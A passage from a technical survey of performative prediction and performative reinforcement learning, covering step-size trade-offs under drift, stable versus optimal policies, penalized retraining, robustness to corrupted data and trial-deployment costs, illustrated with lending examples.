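The second term in Wood and colleagues' error bound does not depend on the step size η, so under their bound smaller steps cannot reduce the effect of sampling noise. This is because they allow the gradient errors to be biased, and biased errors can all push in the same direction. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) instead assumes that the errors average to zero. Smaller steps then do reduce the effect of noise, and the learner faces a trade-off in choosing the step size.

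For data that drift but do not react, they bound the expected squared distance from the best model, up to a constant factor, by

(1 − ηm)ᵗ × (initial squared distance) + ησ²/m + (Δ/(ηm))².

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradient and Δ the typical movement of the best model per round. The first term dies out. Of the other two, the noise term favors small steps and the drift term large ones. With m = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01:

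| Step size η | Noise | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.030 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.50 |

The step size in the middle row is close to the best choice, η = (2Δ²/(mσ²))^(1/3). If that formula gives more than 1/(2β), the learner should use 1/(2β), the largest step the theorem allows. Cutler and colleagues extend their guarantees to data that also react, with the stable model as the target and m − εβ in place of m. At ρ = 0.5, the best achievable total in the example rises from 0.088 to 0.22, even if the stable model moves no faster.

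When drift is small relative to noise, they recommend starting with large steps and repeatedly moving the step size halfway towards its best value. This gets close to the minimum error sooner than using that value from the start. They also prove versions of their bounds that hold with high probability in a single run, which matters to a lender because it cannot rerun the economy and average the results.

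### When only part of the data reacts

Lee and Zrnic model the data as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ.

A share αₜ of the data comes from an outside distribution Pₜ, which may change over time but does not depend on the lender's model. The rest reacts to the model immediately and without memory, as in the original theory.

Full retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − αₜ)ρ, so the guarantee holds if (1 − α)ρ < 1, where α is the smallest outside share in any round. A lender with ρ = 1.2 has no guarantee if everyone reacts, but it has one if at least a quarter of its data in every round comes from people who don't react, since 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9.

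The outside share also affects how far the stable model moves. Lee and Zrnic bound its movement in a round by

β/(m − (1 − αₜ)εβ) × (αₜW₁(Pₜ, Pₜ₊₁) + C|αₜ − αₜ₊₁|),

where C bounds the distance between the reacting and outside data. So the stable model can move because the outside population changes or because its share does. A large share that never changes is helpful, as it dilutes the feedback and stays still. A large share that changes unpredictably gives the learner a target it cannot follow.

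Because the target moves, stability regret and optimality regret compare the learner with a moving benchmark. Stability regret is the learner's performative risk minus that of the current stable model, summed over T rounds. Optimality regret uses the current optimal model instead. Both evaluate each benchmark model on the data it would itself produce, whereas ordinary regret evaluates a fixed model on the data the learner saw.

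For full retraining, they prove that stability regret is at most

G/(1 − κ) × (initial distance + S),

where κ = (1 − α)ρ, G limits how fast the performative risk changes with the model, and S is the total distance the stable model travels. The proof adds each round's movement to the shrinking distance and sums over rounds. If the stable model eventually stops, regret stays bounded. If it moves by 0.01 every round, the bound allows an average excess loss of up to about 0.01G/(1 − κ) per round indefinitely.

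The table gives their main bounds up to constants. O is the total distance the optimal model travels and d is the number of parameters. The last two rows assume that the performative risk is convex.

| Method | Benchmark | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining, or one exact gradient step per round | Stable | 1 + S |
| Lazy deployment with about tʳ samples in round t, r > 2 | Stable | 1 + S |
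| Greedy deployment | Stable | √T, if movement shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/2) |
| Two models per round | Optimal | d√T(1 + O) |
| One model and one sample per round | Optimal | √d T^(3/4)(1 + O) |

Greedy deployment does worst among the methods that seek stability. Its steps shrink like 1/t, so eventually it can hardly follow a moving target. Lee and Zrnic do not know whether a better analysis would show it matching the other methods. Cutler and colleagues' results suggest that a constant step would suit persistent drift better.

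A learner can have low stability regret and still perform badly. In the example from Miller and colleagues where the stable model is the worst one available, every other model has negative stability regret, and a learner that tracked the stable model perfectly would do worse than one that ignored it.

Optimality regret avoids this problem, but the learner needs to know how the risk itself changes with the model. In the two-model method, it picks a random direction u, deploys θ + hu and θ − hu for a small h, and estimates the gradient of the performative risk as

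(d/2h) × (PRₜ(θ + hu) − PRₜ(θ − hu)) × u.

This method is derivative-free because it uses only measured losses. Both models face the same outside conditions, so comparing them isolates the lender's influence. With only one model per round, the learner instead multiplies the one observed loss by (d/h)u, which gives an estimate that is correct on average but much noisier.

These bounds are of little use unless the optimum moves slowly. With two models per round, the average excess loss is guaranteed to vanish only if O grows more slowly than √T. With one model, the guarantee requires O to grow more slowly than T^(1/4). The bounds also apply only if the risk is convex. Under mixture dominance, a further condition on the distribution map, the risk is convex if (1 − αₜ)ρ is at most ½. To meet that condition, a lender with ρ = 0.8 would need at least 37.5% of its data to come from outside.

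Lee and Zrnic tested the stability results on simulated applicants based on a credit dataset of 30,000 people. When the outside population changed at random every round, regret was lower if its share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside population stayed fixed, the opposite was true, and regret was lowest when all the data came from outside. Both results fit the theory, although they built the mixture and the applicants' response into the simulation.

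### Seeking the long-run optimum in a slow population

A derivative-free learner has more trouble when people adjust gradually. Under geometric decay with δ = 0.2, a model has had only a fifth of its eventual effect on the population after one round in place.

*Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Ratliff and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error from measuring today's population instead of the settled one. It gives algorithms that converge to the long-run optimum when the long-run risk is strongly convex. If the learner observes only losses, it needs on the order of d²/a² samples to reach accuracy a with d parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of parameters or halving the target error therefore takes about four times as many samples. The researchers tested the algorithms in simulations based on data from SFpark, a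 San Francisco pilot that varied the price of curbside parking. Accounting for the drivers' reaction lowered expected costs for the institution and, to the researchers' surprise, for the drivers too.

*Two-Timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data* (Liu, Li and Wai, 2024) combines derivative-free learning with samples from a Markov chain like Li and Wai's. The step size and the perturbation size both shrink over time. Smaller perturbations make the gradient estimate more accurate on average but noisier, so the step size has to shrink faster than the perturbation size.

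The earlier loan example with memory shows how Izzo and colleagues' method can recover a long-run effect from recent deployments. In that example, the strength of the link between steady income and repayment is q, which follows qₜ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ + 0.2qₜ₋₁. Suppose the lender starts at the stable model, θ = 1/3, and raises θ to 0.4 for two rounds. In the first round q rises by 0.0133, which is 0.2 times the change in θ. In the second it rises by another 0.0027, which is 0.2 times the previous rise. These two ratios give a long-run effect of θ on q of 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

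Outside drift can make this calculation badly wrong. If an improving economy also adds 0.005 to q each round, the lender sees rises of 0.0183 and 0.0087, and the same arithmetic gives a long-run effect of 0.52, more than twice the true value of 0.25. The lender could avoid this error by giving the new model to a random half of its applicants and keeping the old one for the rest. The gap in q between the halves would be 0.0133 after one round and 0.016 after two, with or without the drift, and the lender would recover the true value.

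## When is a policy stable if deploying it changes the environment?

So far, the learner has made one prediction per person. A lender also manages accounts over many months, and its action on an account this month affects the account's state next month. A Markov decision process describes this kind of problem, but in the standard model the rewards and transition probabilities are fixed. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) let both depend on the policy the learner deploys.

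Suppose a credit card account is either current or late each month, and the lender can respond to a late account by waiting or by offering a payment plan. A plan changes the chance that the customer who receives it catches up, and an ordinary MDP already covers this effect. But if the lender offers plans freely, other customers may learn that a missed payment brings easier terms. More of them will then miss a payment, which means the policy has changed the MDP's transition probabilities.

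### Stable policies

Deploying a policy π produces an MDP with rewards r_π and transition probabilities P_π. The states, the actions, the discount factor γ and the starting distribution stay the same. Let V(π′; π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π′ in the MDP that π produces. The policy π is performatively stable if no π′ has a V(π′; π) higher than V(π; π). As in prediction, this comparison ignores how the environment would change if π′ were deployed instead.

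A performatively optimal policy maximises V(π; π), which does count those changes. Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a single state and two actions. If the policy chooses action a with probability θ, the rewards are ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. The only stable policy always chooses b and earns ½ per step. Choosing a a quarter of the time earns ½ + ε/8, because it raises the reward for b. (Retraining methods generally aim for stable policies, as *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, and reaching optimal ones takes other methods.)

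### Occupancy measures

Mandal and colleagues let the learner choose an occupancy measure instead of a policy directly. The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the expected number of times the learner takes action a in state s, with a visit t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ. Over all states and actions, these weighted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

In the credit card example, suppose an account starts out current, and each month 10% of current accounts become late and half of late accounts catch up. At γ = 0.9, the account spends 8.59 discounted months current and 1.41 late. If the lender offers a plan in half of the late months, d(late, plan) is 0.70. Dividing this by the 1.41 late months recovers the policy, which offers a plan to a late account with probability ½.

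A vector d is a possible occupancy measure if it has no negative entries and satisfies a flow constraint for every state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} d(s′, a) P(s′, a, s)

Here p₀ is the starting distribution. The constraint means that visits to s have to come either from starting there or from moving there.

The value of a policy with occupancy measure d is Σ d(s, a) r(s, a), which is linear in d, so in a fixed MDP any average of two optimal occupancy measures is also optimal. Averaging two optimal policies state by state doesn't always give an optimal policy. For example, one policy might go left and act well there but have a bad rule for the right side, which it never visits, while the other does the reverse. Their average visits both sides and sometimes uses the bad rules.

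This matters because the standard way to prove that a stable solution exists, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, requires the set of best responses to be convex. Mandal and colleagues use it to show that a stable occupancy measure exists if the environment has finite sensitivities ε_r and ε_p:

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖

These are Euclidean distances, and r_d and P_d are the rewards and transitions that result from deploying the policy recovered from d. If a small change in the policy can change the environment abruptly, there may be no stable policy, just as there may be no stable model in prediction. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that choosing at random among policies only partly solves this problem.

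### What is harder than in prediction

In prediction, the lender can choose from the same set of models whatever the applicants do, but in reinforcement learning, a change in the transitions also changes which occupancy measures are possible. If customers react to the payment plans and 20% of current accounts become late each month, the same policy gives 7.53 months current and 2.47 late. The old split of 8.59 and 1.41 violates the new flow constraints. The contraction argument for retraining in prediction compares two models chosen from the same set, so it doesn't apply directly here.

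The data are also more limited. A lender choosing a prediction model can evaluate every model on one sample of applicants, but a lender that never offers payment plans has no records of what happens after one, and collecting more data under the same policy doesn't help. Mandal and colleagues therefore assume overlap, meaning that the best policy for the new environment visits any state–action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. The learner can then reweight its records to estimate how other policies would perform. The number of samples their theorem requires per round grows with B² and with 1/δ⁴, where δ is the allowed distance from the stable solution, so halving that distance requires 16 times as much data.

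### Retraining with a penalty

A linear objective has no curvature, so a tiny change in rewards can switch the solution from one action to another. Suppose a company sends a share θ of its drivers down road A and the rest down road B, and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. The rewards are 0.5 − 0.1(θ − 0.5) for road A and 0.5 + 0.1(θ − 0.5) for road B. An even split is stable, but if the company starts with everyone on road A, retraining sends everyone to B, then back to A, and so on forever.

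Mandal and colleagues add a penalty, so that each round the learner chooses the d that maximises

Σ d(s, a) rₜ(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖²

subject to the flow constraints of the current environment. The weight λ plays the role that strong convexity m played in prediction. In the road example with γ = 0.9, each retraining multiplies the distance from an even split by −0.01/λ. With λ = 0.02, road A's share goes from 1 to 0.25 to 0.625 and approaches ½. Any λ above 0.01 is enough.

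To prove convergence in general, Mandal and colleagues have to deal with the moving constraints, and they do so by switching to the dual problem:

1. They attach a multiplier h(s) to each state's flow constraint. At the solution, d(s, a) equals (r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ h(s′)P(s, a, s′))/λ, at least where d is positive.
2. The learner can now solve for h instead of d. The multipliers can take any values, so the transitions affect the objective but no longer the set of allowed choices.
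3. The dual objective has curvature of at least A(1 − γ)²/λ, where A is the number of actions. A limited change in the environment therefore moves the best h by a limited amount, by the same reasoning as in prediction.
4. The formula in the first step turns this into a limit on how far d moves.

With S states, each round then multiplies the distance from the stable d by at most

12 S^{3/2}(2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (λ(1 − γ)⁴)

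and retraining converges if this is below 1, or equivalently if

λ > 12 S^{3/2}(2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

### How heavy the penalty has to be

For 10 states, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, the condition requires λ to be above about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10. With two actions per state, the penalty is about 190,000 even when visits are spread equally over the 20 state–action pairs.

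A learner with this objective practically ignores the rewards. Suppose two actions in a state lead to the same states, but one earns 1 and the other 0. The formula for d implies that the learner takes the better action only 1/76,000 of a visit more often. If the state gets one visit, the learner takes the better action with probability of about 50.0007% and the other with about 49.9993%. The penalty favors an even spread of visits, so the learner may also prefer an action just because it leads to rarely visited states.

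Mandal and colleagues bound how much less reward the penalized stable policy earns than the best policy for its own environment. The bound is proportional to S^{3/2}(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁶, which is about 316,000 here before multiplying by the constant. Since the total reward is at most 10, the bound is uninformative in this case.

The condition on λ is sufficient but not necessary, and it is much stricter than this example requires. When the transitions are fixed, maximising the penalized objective means finding the possible d closest to r/λ. Projecting two points onto a fixed convex set cannot move them further apart, so each round multiplies distances by at most ε_r/λ. This factor is below 1 for any λ above 0.01, which guarantees convergence, as in the road example. With λ = 0.02, the penalty never exceeds 1, so rewards still matter.

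Two published results fall between these extremes. Mandal and colleagues' second theorem covers a learner that takes one gradient step per round and then projects onto the current constraints. With their step size of 1/λ, this update is identical to full retraining, but the theorem requires a λ of only about 510 here. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) studies environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a list of known features. An ordinary table of states is the special case where each state–action pair has its own feature. In that case, if the transitions are fixed, the paper's condition becomes λ > 3.125ε_r.

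| Guarantee for the example | λ required |
|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, full retraining | 76,000 |
| Mandal and colleagues, gradient step of size 1/λ | 510 |
| Mandal and Radanović | 0.03 |
| Projection onto a fixed set | 0.01 |

### When the transitions react

Mandal and colleagues conclude from their first theorem that, for any given sensitivities, some λ guarantees convergence. This conclusion fails if the transitions react strongly enough. For example, if every reward is the same, the total reward is constant, so the learner picks the possible d with the smallest norm regardless of λ. That choice still depends on the transitions.

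For example, suppose that in the starting state, action a always leads to state 1, while action b leads to state 1 with probability p and to state 2 otherwise. The learner then stays in whichever state it reaches, where it has two interchangeable actions. At γ = 0.9, the smallest norm comes from choosing a half the time if p = 0, but only 4.5% of the time if p = ½, because b alone then spreads the visits almost evenly. If the first policy makes p rise to ½ and the second makes it fall back to 0, retraining alternates between them forever. A sensitivity ε_p of about 1.1 is enough for this to happen, and no value of λ prevents it.

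The proof seems to go wrong where it bounds the size of h by 3S/(1 − γ)². The derivation of this bound holds only for λ up to roughly the number of state–action pairs, and for larger λ, h can grow with λ. The theorem is therefore more credible when the sensitivities are small enough to allow a modest λ.

The other two theorems avoid this problem by limiting the sensitivity of the transitions separately. In the gradient-step theorem, ε_p must be below the smaller of (1 − γ)⁴/(100γ³S) and γS/3. For 10 states and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 0.00000014, which hardly allows the transitions to react. Mandal and Radanović's limit is much looser, but a larger λ does not relax it either.

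They use features mainly to handle large numbers of states. If the features stay equally informative and the deployed policy covers them well enough, the number of samples required depends on the number of features, not the number of states. They also estimate sensitivities for environments made up of other agents that respond to the learner. Their bound increases with how sharply the agents respond and grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a learner facing many independent agents may have no useful guarantee.

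### Grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested retraining in a simulated grid where several agents share control of one actor. A principal chooses the direction of each move, and the other agents, called followers, can override it by majority. Most cells carry a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, dangerous ones carry a penalty of 0.5, and a follower loses 0.05 each time it intervenes. Reaching the goal earns 1. The followers see maps with some of the penalties altered, so they may override good moves. Because they respond to the principal's policy, the principal's environment changes when its policy does.

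The runs used γ = 0.9 and 1,000 rounds of retraining. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the followers switched very sharply to whichever action looked better (a setting of 200 in the response formula). When their response was much smoother (a setting of 10), retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased. Gradient steps converged when the step size was at most about 1/λ and diverged when it was much larger.

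In further runs, the principal had to learn from sampled trajectories of up to 100 steps. More trajectories brought it, on average over 20 random seeds, closer to the stable solution. With 500 or 1,000 trajectories per round, optimising directly from the reweighted records worked better than first estimating the rewards and transitions.

The experiments support the theory's general prediction that smoother responses and heavier penalties help. They also suggest that penalties far below the theoretical requirement can be enough. However, the followers responded according to a programmed formula, and real customers may not respond so smoothly.

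### Environments that adjust gradually

Customers who learn about payment plans will not all change their behavior in the same month. Rank and colleagues therefore let the new rewards and transitions depend on the previous ones as well as on the deployed policy. In the notation used earlier for populations with memory, a difference between two environments is multiplied by at most a in the next round, and each unit of difference between policies adds at most b. If a is below 1, the environment settles under a fixed policy, and a policy is stable if it is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it repeatedly. Rank and colleagues again use the squared penalty on d.

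A new scheme, mixed delayed retraining, has been compared with repeated and delayed retraining. Like delayed retraining, it keeps each policy for k rounds, but it trains on data from all k rounds instead of only the last, taking more from the later rounds.

Delayed retraining takes fewer retraining runs but more rounds, as it does in prediction. Take 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and a = 0.9, and suppose the learner has to get within 0.01 of the stable d. For learners that observe the environment exactly, the bounds are 157 runs with repeated retraining and 8 with delayed retraining. But if b = 0.05 and the environment moves by at most 1 per round, the delayed learner has to keep each policy for 73 rounds, so the 8 runs take 584 rounds in total.

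Rank and colleagues also find that delayed retraining needs a smaller λ when the environment reacts weakly to the policy, because its condition has b as a factor and the condition for repeated retraining does not. This advantage may only reflect how the conditions were proved. If the best d moves by at most C/λ per unit change in the environment, the algebra used earlier for prediction gives the condition a + bC/λ < 1 for retraining every round, or equivalently λ > bC/(1 − a). This condition also has b as a factor, and it is the same one that applies once the environment has settled.

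### Pooling data from several deployments

A delayed learner discards the data from all but the last round before each retraining. The discarded data describe an environment that was still adjusting, but if it adjusts slowly, consecutive rounds are similar, so the older data are nearly as informative as the new data and including them reduces sampling noise.

In the mixed scheme, each round contributes v times as many samples as the one before, where v is greater than 1. If k = 3, v = 1.1 and the learner can collect 1,000 samples per round, it trains on about 826 from the first round, 909 from the second and 1,000 from the third. The total is 2,735, compared with 1,000 under delayed retraining.

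The theorem requires v to be above 1/a. Data from g rounds before the last can be about 1/aᵍ times as far from the settled environment as the newest data, but there are only 1/vᵍ times as many of them. When v is above 1/a, the amount of data shrinks faster than the distance grows as g increases, so older data add less and less error. An environment that changes slowly has a close to 1, so v can be close to 1 too, and the learner can use nearly all of its data.

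Pooling can also reduce the distortion from the penalty. In all three schemes, the required number of samples falls in proportion to 1/λ², so a learner with little data may need a larger λ. Pooling gives the learner more usable data per retraining, so it can keep λ smaller and stay closer to the original objective.

Rank and colleagues compared the schemes in a two-agent version of the grid world. Each round, the second agent's new policy was a weighted average of its latest response and its previous policy, with the latest response weighted at 0.5 or 0.15. The other settings were λ = 0.1, k = 3, v = 1.1 and 1,000 trajectories per round, with 20 trials. Mixed delayed retraining settled fastest at both weights and varied least between trials, even though it retrained only a third as often as repeated retraining. Its speed changed little when v varied between 1.1 and 1.8 or when k varied.

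The comparison uses each run's distance from the average of its own last ten occupancy measures, after nearly 12,000 deployments. It therefore shows how quickly each method settles, but not which method settles on policies that earn more.

### Corrupted data and physical systems

Retraining also assumes that no one has tampered with the records. Fake accounts can distort what a recommender system learns, and the distorted policy then influences real users and their later data. Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allow an adversary to alter a fixed share of each round's records, including making rewards arbitrarily large. For each entry of the gradient with respect to d, their learner finds the median, discards the values furthest from it, and averages the rest. Retraining then approaches a stable policy, and the part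 of the remaining error due to corruption is proportional to the square root of the corrupted share.

They tested this on an 8 × 8 grid where visiting a cell more often lowered its reward. With 1% of the records corrupted, retraining with ordinary averages oscillated more as the false rewards grew, while the robust version was almost unaffected. When they instead increased the share of corrupted records, both versions got worse.

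In engineering, the state is often a set of continuous quantities, such as position and speed, that evolve by linear equations. In *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, Cai, Han and Cao (2024) let the controller's policy change those equations. They give sufficient conditions for a unique stable controller, which repeated stochastic gradient descent can find. If the system is strongly stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own, the sensitivities only need a small sum over all time steps. In an unstable system, they also need to be smaller at earlier steps, because an early disturbance has more time to grow.

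## Can a learner find the best policy and not just a stable one?

Retraining with a penalty can reach a stable policy, but a different policy may earn more once the environment has responded to it. In the one-state example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy that chooses action a with probability θ produces the rewards

r(a) = ½ − εθ and r(b) = ½ + εθ.

With ε = 0.2, the stable policy of always choosing b earns 0.5 per step. A learner that chooses a with probability θ = ¼ earns 0.45 when it chooses a and 0.55 when it chooses b, for an average of 0.525. No policy does better, because the average reward is ½ + εθ − 2εθ², which peaks at θ = ¼.

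The whole gain comes from the higher reward for b, which the learner receives three times as often as the lower reward for a. A shop relies on the same effect when it sells a few products at a loss to attract customers. Retraining would lose the gain, because the reward for b is 0.1 higher than the reward for a at θ = ¼, so the retrained learner would stop choosing a.

*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a lending example in which the average credit score of future applicants depends on how many loans the bank approves now. If approvals raise later scores, the bank may profit overall by approving some loans that each lose a little money.

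### The gradient of the performative value

Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s when the learner follows its policy in the environment that the policy produces, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity when the first action is a. Then

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, a), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The policy's parameters affect π, r and P. Differentiating both equations gives one term for each of the three, plus the gradient of V at the next state. Substituting for that last gradient again and again turns the result into a sum over all future visits, which the occupancy measure d counts:

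∇V = Σ d(s) Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s) + Σ d(s, a) ∇r(s, a) + γ Σ d(s, a) V(s′) ∇P(s′ | s, a)

The first sum is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the environment as fixed. The other two sums measure how the policy changes the rewards and the transitions, as the influence term does in prediction. In the one-state example, the ordinary gradient per step is −2εθ and the reward term is ε(1 − 2θ). At the stable policy they are 0 and 0.2, so using a slightly more would increase the reward. At θ = ¼ they are −0.1 and 0.1, so they cancel.

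The transition term can change the lender's decision in the credit card example, where an account spends 8.59 discounted months current. Suppose offering slightly more payment plans raises the monthly chance of a missed payment by 0.01, and a late account is worth 2 less than a current one. The transition term is then about 0.9 × 8.59 × 0.01 × (−2) = −0.15. If the ordinary gradient showed a gain of 0.10, a lender following it alone would offer more plans and lose 0.05.

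### Estimating the gradient by trying nearby policies

A lender rarely knows how its policy affects rewards and transitions. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang avoid the need for this knowledge by adapting the two-model method from prediction to policies. Each iteration works as follows:

1. The learner deploys π + δu and π − δu, with a small δ, for each of N random directions u of length 1. The directions keep the action probabilities in each state summing to 1.
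2. It estimates the gradient as (S(A − 1)/(2Nδ)) Σ [V(π + δu) − V(π − δu)] u, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.
3. In each state, it finds the action with the largest entry in this estimate. It then forms a target policy that gives this action as much probability as possible, leaving a small minimum Δ for every other action.
4. It moves the current policy a small fraction of the way towards the target.

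The last two steps are the Frank–Wolfe update. An average of two allowed policies is also allowed, so the learner never has to project the result back onto the set of allowed policies.

In the one-state example, a learner at θ = 0.1 would deploy θ = 0.09 and θ = 0.11, which earn 0.51476 and 0.51716. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives an estimated slope of 0.12, so the learner moves towards a. Once θ passes ¼, the estimate turns negative and the learner moves back.

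### When a stationary policy is optimal

A policy is stationary if no small change to it would increase its value. Such a policy may be the best only among similar policies. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding an entropy bonus to the reward. The bonus, −λ log π(a | s), is larger for less likely actions, so it favors policies that spread probability across more actions.

They prove that for any two policies π₀ and π₁,

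V(π₁) ≤ V(π₀) + G/D − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

Here V includes the bonus, and G is the steepest improvement available at π₀, so G is 0 if π₀ is stationary. Every policy spends at least a share D of discounted time in each state. μ increases with the curvature that the bonus provides and decreases with the strength of the environment's reaction. If μ is at least 0, no policy can beat a stationary one.

To see why, suppose π₁ is better than π₀, and consider a path of policies between them, formed by mixing their occupancy measures. In a fixed environment, the reward changes linearly along the path, and the entropy bonus bends the value above the straight line between the two ends. The value therefore rises as soon as the learner leaves π₀, so π₀ is not stationary. An environment that reacts to the policy can bend the value down. The value still rises from π₀ if the bonus's upward bend is at least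 as large as the worst downward bend, which μ ≥ 0 guarantees.

The condition can require a bonus so large that it removes most of the gain. In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, the formula for μ requires λ to be at least 11.3. With that bonus, the optimal θ is about 0.496, where the reward is only 0.501, compared with 0.525 at the true optimum. A much smaller bonus also works here, because the value is already concave. With λ = 0.01, the optimal θ is about 0.26 and the reward is almost exactly 0.525.

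If the transitions react too strongly, no λ is large enough. For 10 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the condition can hold only if the transition sensitivity is below about 0.000002.

Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability of choosing it. The uniform policy earns ¼ per step, while always choosing the same action in a state earns 1. Both their method and retraining started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed there because that policy is stable, while their method found better ones. This shows how poor a stable policy can be, but retraining could not have found anything else from that starting point. The theorem doesn't cover the simulation, which used λ = 0.5, because its condition would require λ to be at least 20,000.

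### Using a model of the environment's response

Basu and colleagues instead compute the gradient from trajectories under the current policy, so the learner needs no perturbed deployments. But it has to know or model how the rewards and transition probabilities change with the policy's parameters.

Their formula for the gradient also has three parts, but it weights the transition part by the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), instead of the value of the next state. As printed, this makes the transition part vanish, because the advantage doesn't depend on the next state and the changes in the transition probabilities for a given state and action add up to 0. The algorithm may avoid this problem because it estimates the advantage from the rewards that follow in each sampled trajectory, and those depend on the next state.

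The convergence theorem assumes bounded rewards, and rewards and transitions that change smoothly with the policy. It also assumes overlap between the current policy and the optimal one. The number of iterations needed to get within x of a leftover error is then on the order of

SA²/(x²(1 − γ)³),

multiplied by the square of the overlap bound. For 10 states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and x = 1, this is 40,000 before constants.

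The leftover error is a more serious limitation. In the case analyzed in most detail, where the policy parameters also set the rewards and transitions through known formulas, the error is on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. For comparison, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the total discounted rewards of any two policies differ by at most 20 at that γ. For smooth environments in general, the error shrinks as the environment reacts less strongly to the policy.

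The proof of the stated rate also has a gap. It bounds the average advantage along the optimal policy's path by a multiple of the average advantage along the current policy's path. The second average is always 0, so the bound fails whenever the optimal policy would beat the current one in the current environment, and the rate needs another proof.

Basu and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of retraining on an 8 × 8 version of the grid world with a single follower, using 100 trajectories per iteration and 20 random seeds. After 1,000 iterations, their method reached a value of about 18, or 11 with an entropy bonus. Retraining each round stayed near 0, and mixed delayed retraining also improved little. Mixed delayed retraining was designed for environments that adjust gradually, but the follower here responded at once.

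The reported values are hard to reconcile with the rewards the paper describes. It lists only penalties, and even a reward of 1 at every step would total 10 at the discount factor of 0.9. The ranking may well be right, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### What trial deployments cost

Chen and Huang's method needs on the order of 1/x⁴ policy evaluations to get within x of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Their small simulation used 802,000 evaluations, two for each of 1,000 directions in each of 401 iterations. A computer can do this in under two hours. If each evaluation required a week-long deployment to real customers, running them one after another would take more than 15,000 years.

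Finding a stable solution takes far fewer deployments than finding the best one, at least in prediction. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a learner with d parameters can find a mixture of models that is stable to within error x in about d log(1/x) deployments, up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error then adds a fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total.

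The learner also needs enough decisions under each policy to measure the difference in reward. In the one-state example, the policies with θ = 0.09 and θ = 0.11 differ by 0.0024 in average reward. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner needs about 350,000 decisions under each policy for that difference to be twice its standard error. Comparing θ = 0 with θ = 0.2 would take only about 3,500 decisions each, but the learner would have to treat people much more differently to run the experiment. Some of the policies it tries will also be worse for customers than the current one, and the measured reward may not show this.

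A learner could save time by testing the two policies on random halves of the population, but the result is misleading if customers hear about both policies and respond to the average. With θ = 0.09 for one half and 0.11 for the other, everyone faces the rewards for θ = 0.1, which are 0.48 for a and 0.52 for b. The half with θ = 0.11 gets more of a, so it earns less, and the learner estimates a slope of −0.04 instead of the true 0.12. This estimate is only the ordinary gradient, so following it moves the learner towards the stable policy and away from the optimal one.

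### Learning from individual responses

A lender can use fewer deployments if it knows something about how people respond. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) treats each person's response as a data point, so a round with 1,000 applicants gives the learner 1,000 observations of behavior. A derivative-free method uses only the average payoff.

They divide an applicant's features into fixed ones and a few that the applicant can change, such as whether to hold savings in cash or stocks. Applicants know the policy, and each considers only the chance of approval under each option. These few probabilities are therefore all that matters to the applicant about the policy, however many parameters it has. A classifier called the behavior model learns to predict the applicant's choice from them.

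For the first few rounds, the lender follows the direct gradient and collects data. It then trains the behavior model and uses it to add the influence term.

For example, suppose the lender approves 80% of applicants who hold cash and 50% of those who hold stocks. It earns an average of 100 on each loan to the first group and loses an average of 20 on each loan to the second. The behavior model predicts that 65% of applicants will hold cash, and that raising the approval rate for cash holders by one percentage point will lead another 0.5% of applicants to switch from stocks to cash. The increase directly earns the lender 0.65 per applicant. The switch adds 0.45, because the lender earns an average of 80 per applicant with cash and loses an average of 10 per applicant with stocks. The lender can estimate how many applicants will switch by comparing applicants who already face different approval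 rates, without trying a new policy for each parameter.

This works only if the fixed features affect people's choices solely through the approval chances. If people with steady jobs hold more cash anyway and also face different approval rates, the behavior model's estimates will mix the two effects. Chen and colleagues suggest varying the policy by training it from several random starting points. They also assume that applicants really change their finances, so that holding cash lowers the risk of default. Their convergence theorem assumes that the policy's value is concave. In their simulations, the method still converged when people's responses jumped, a case the theorem does not cover.

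| Method | What the learner must know | What it deploys |
|---|---|---|
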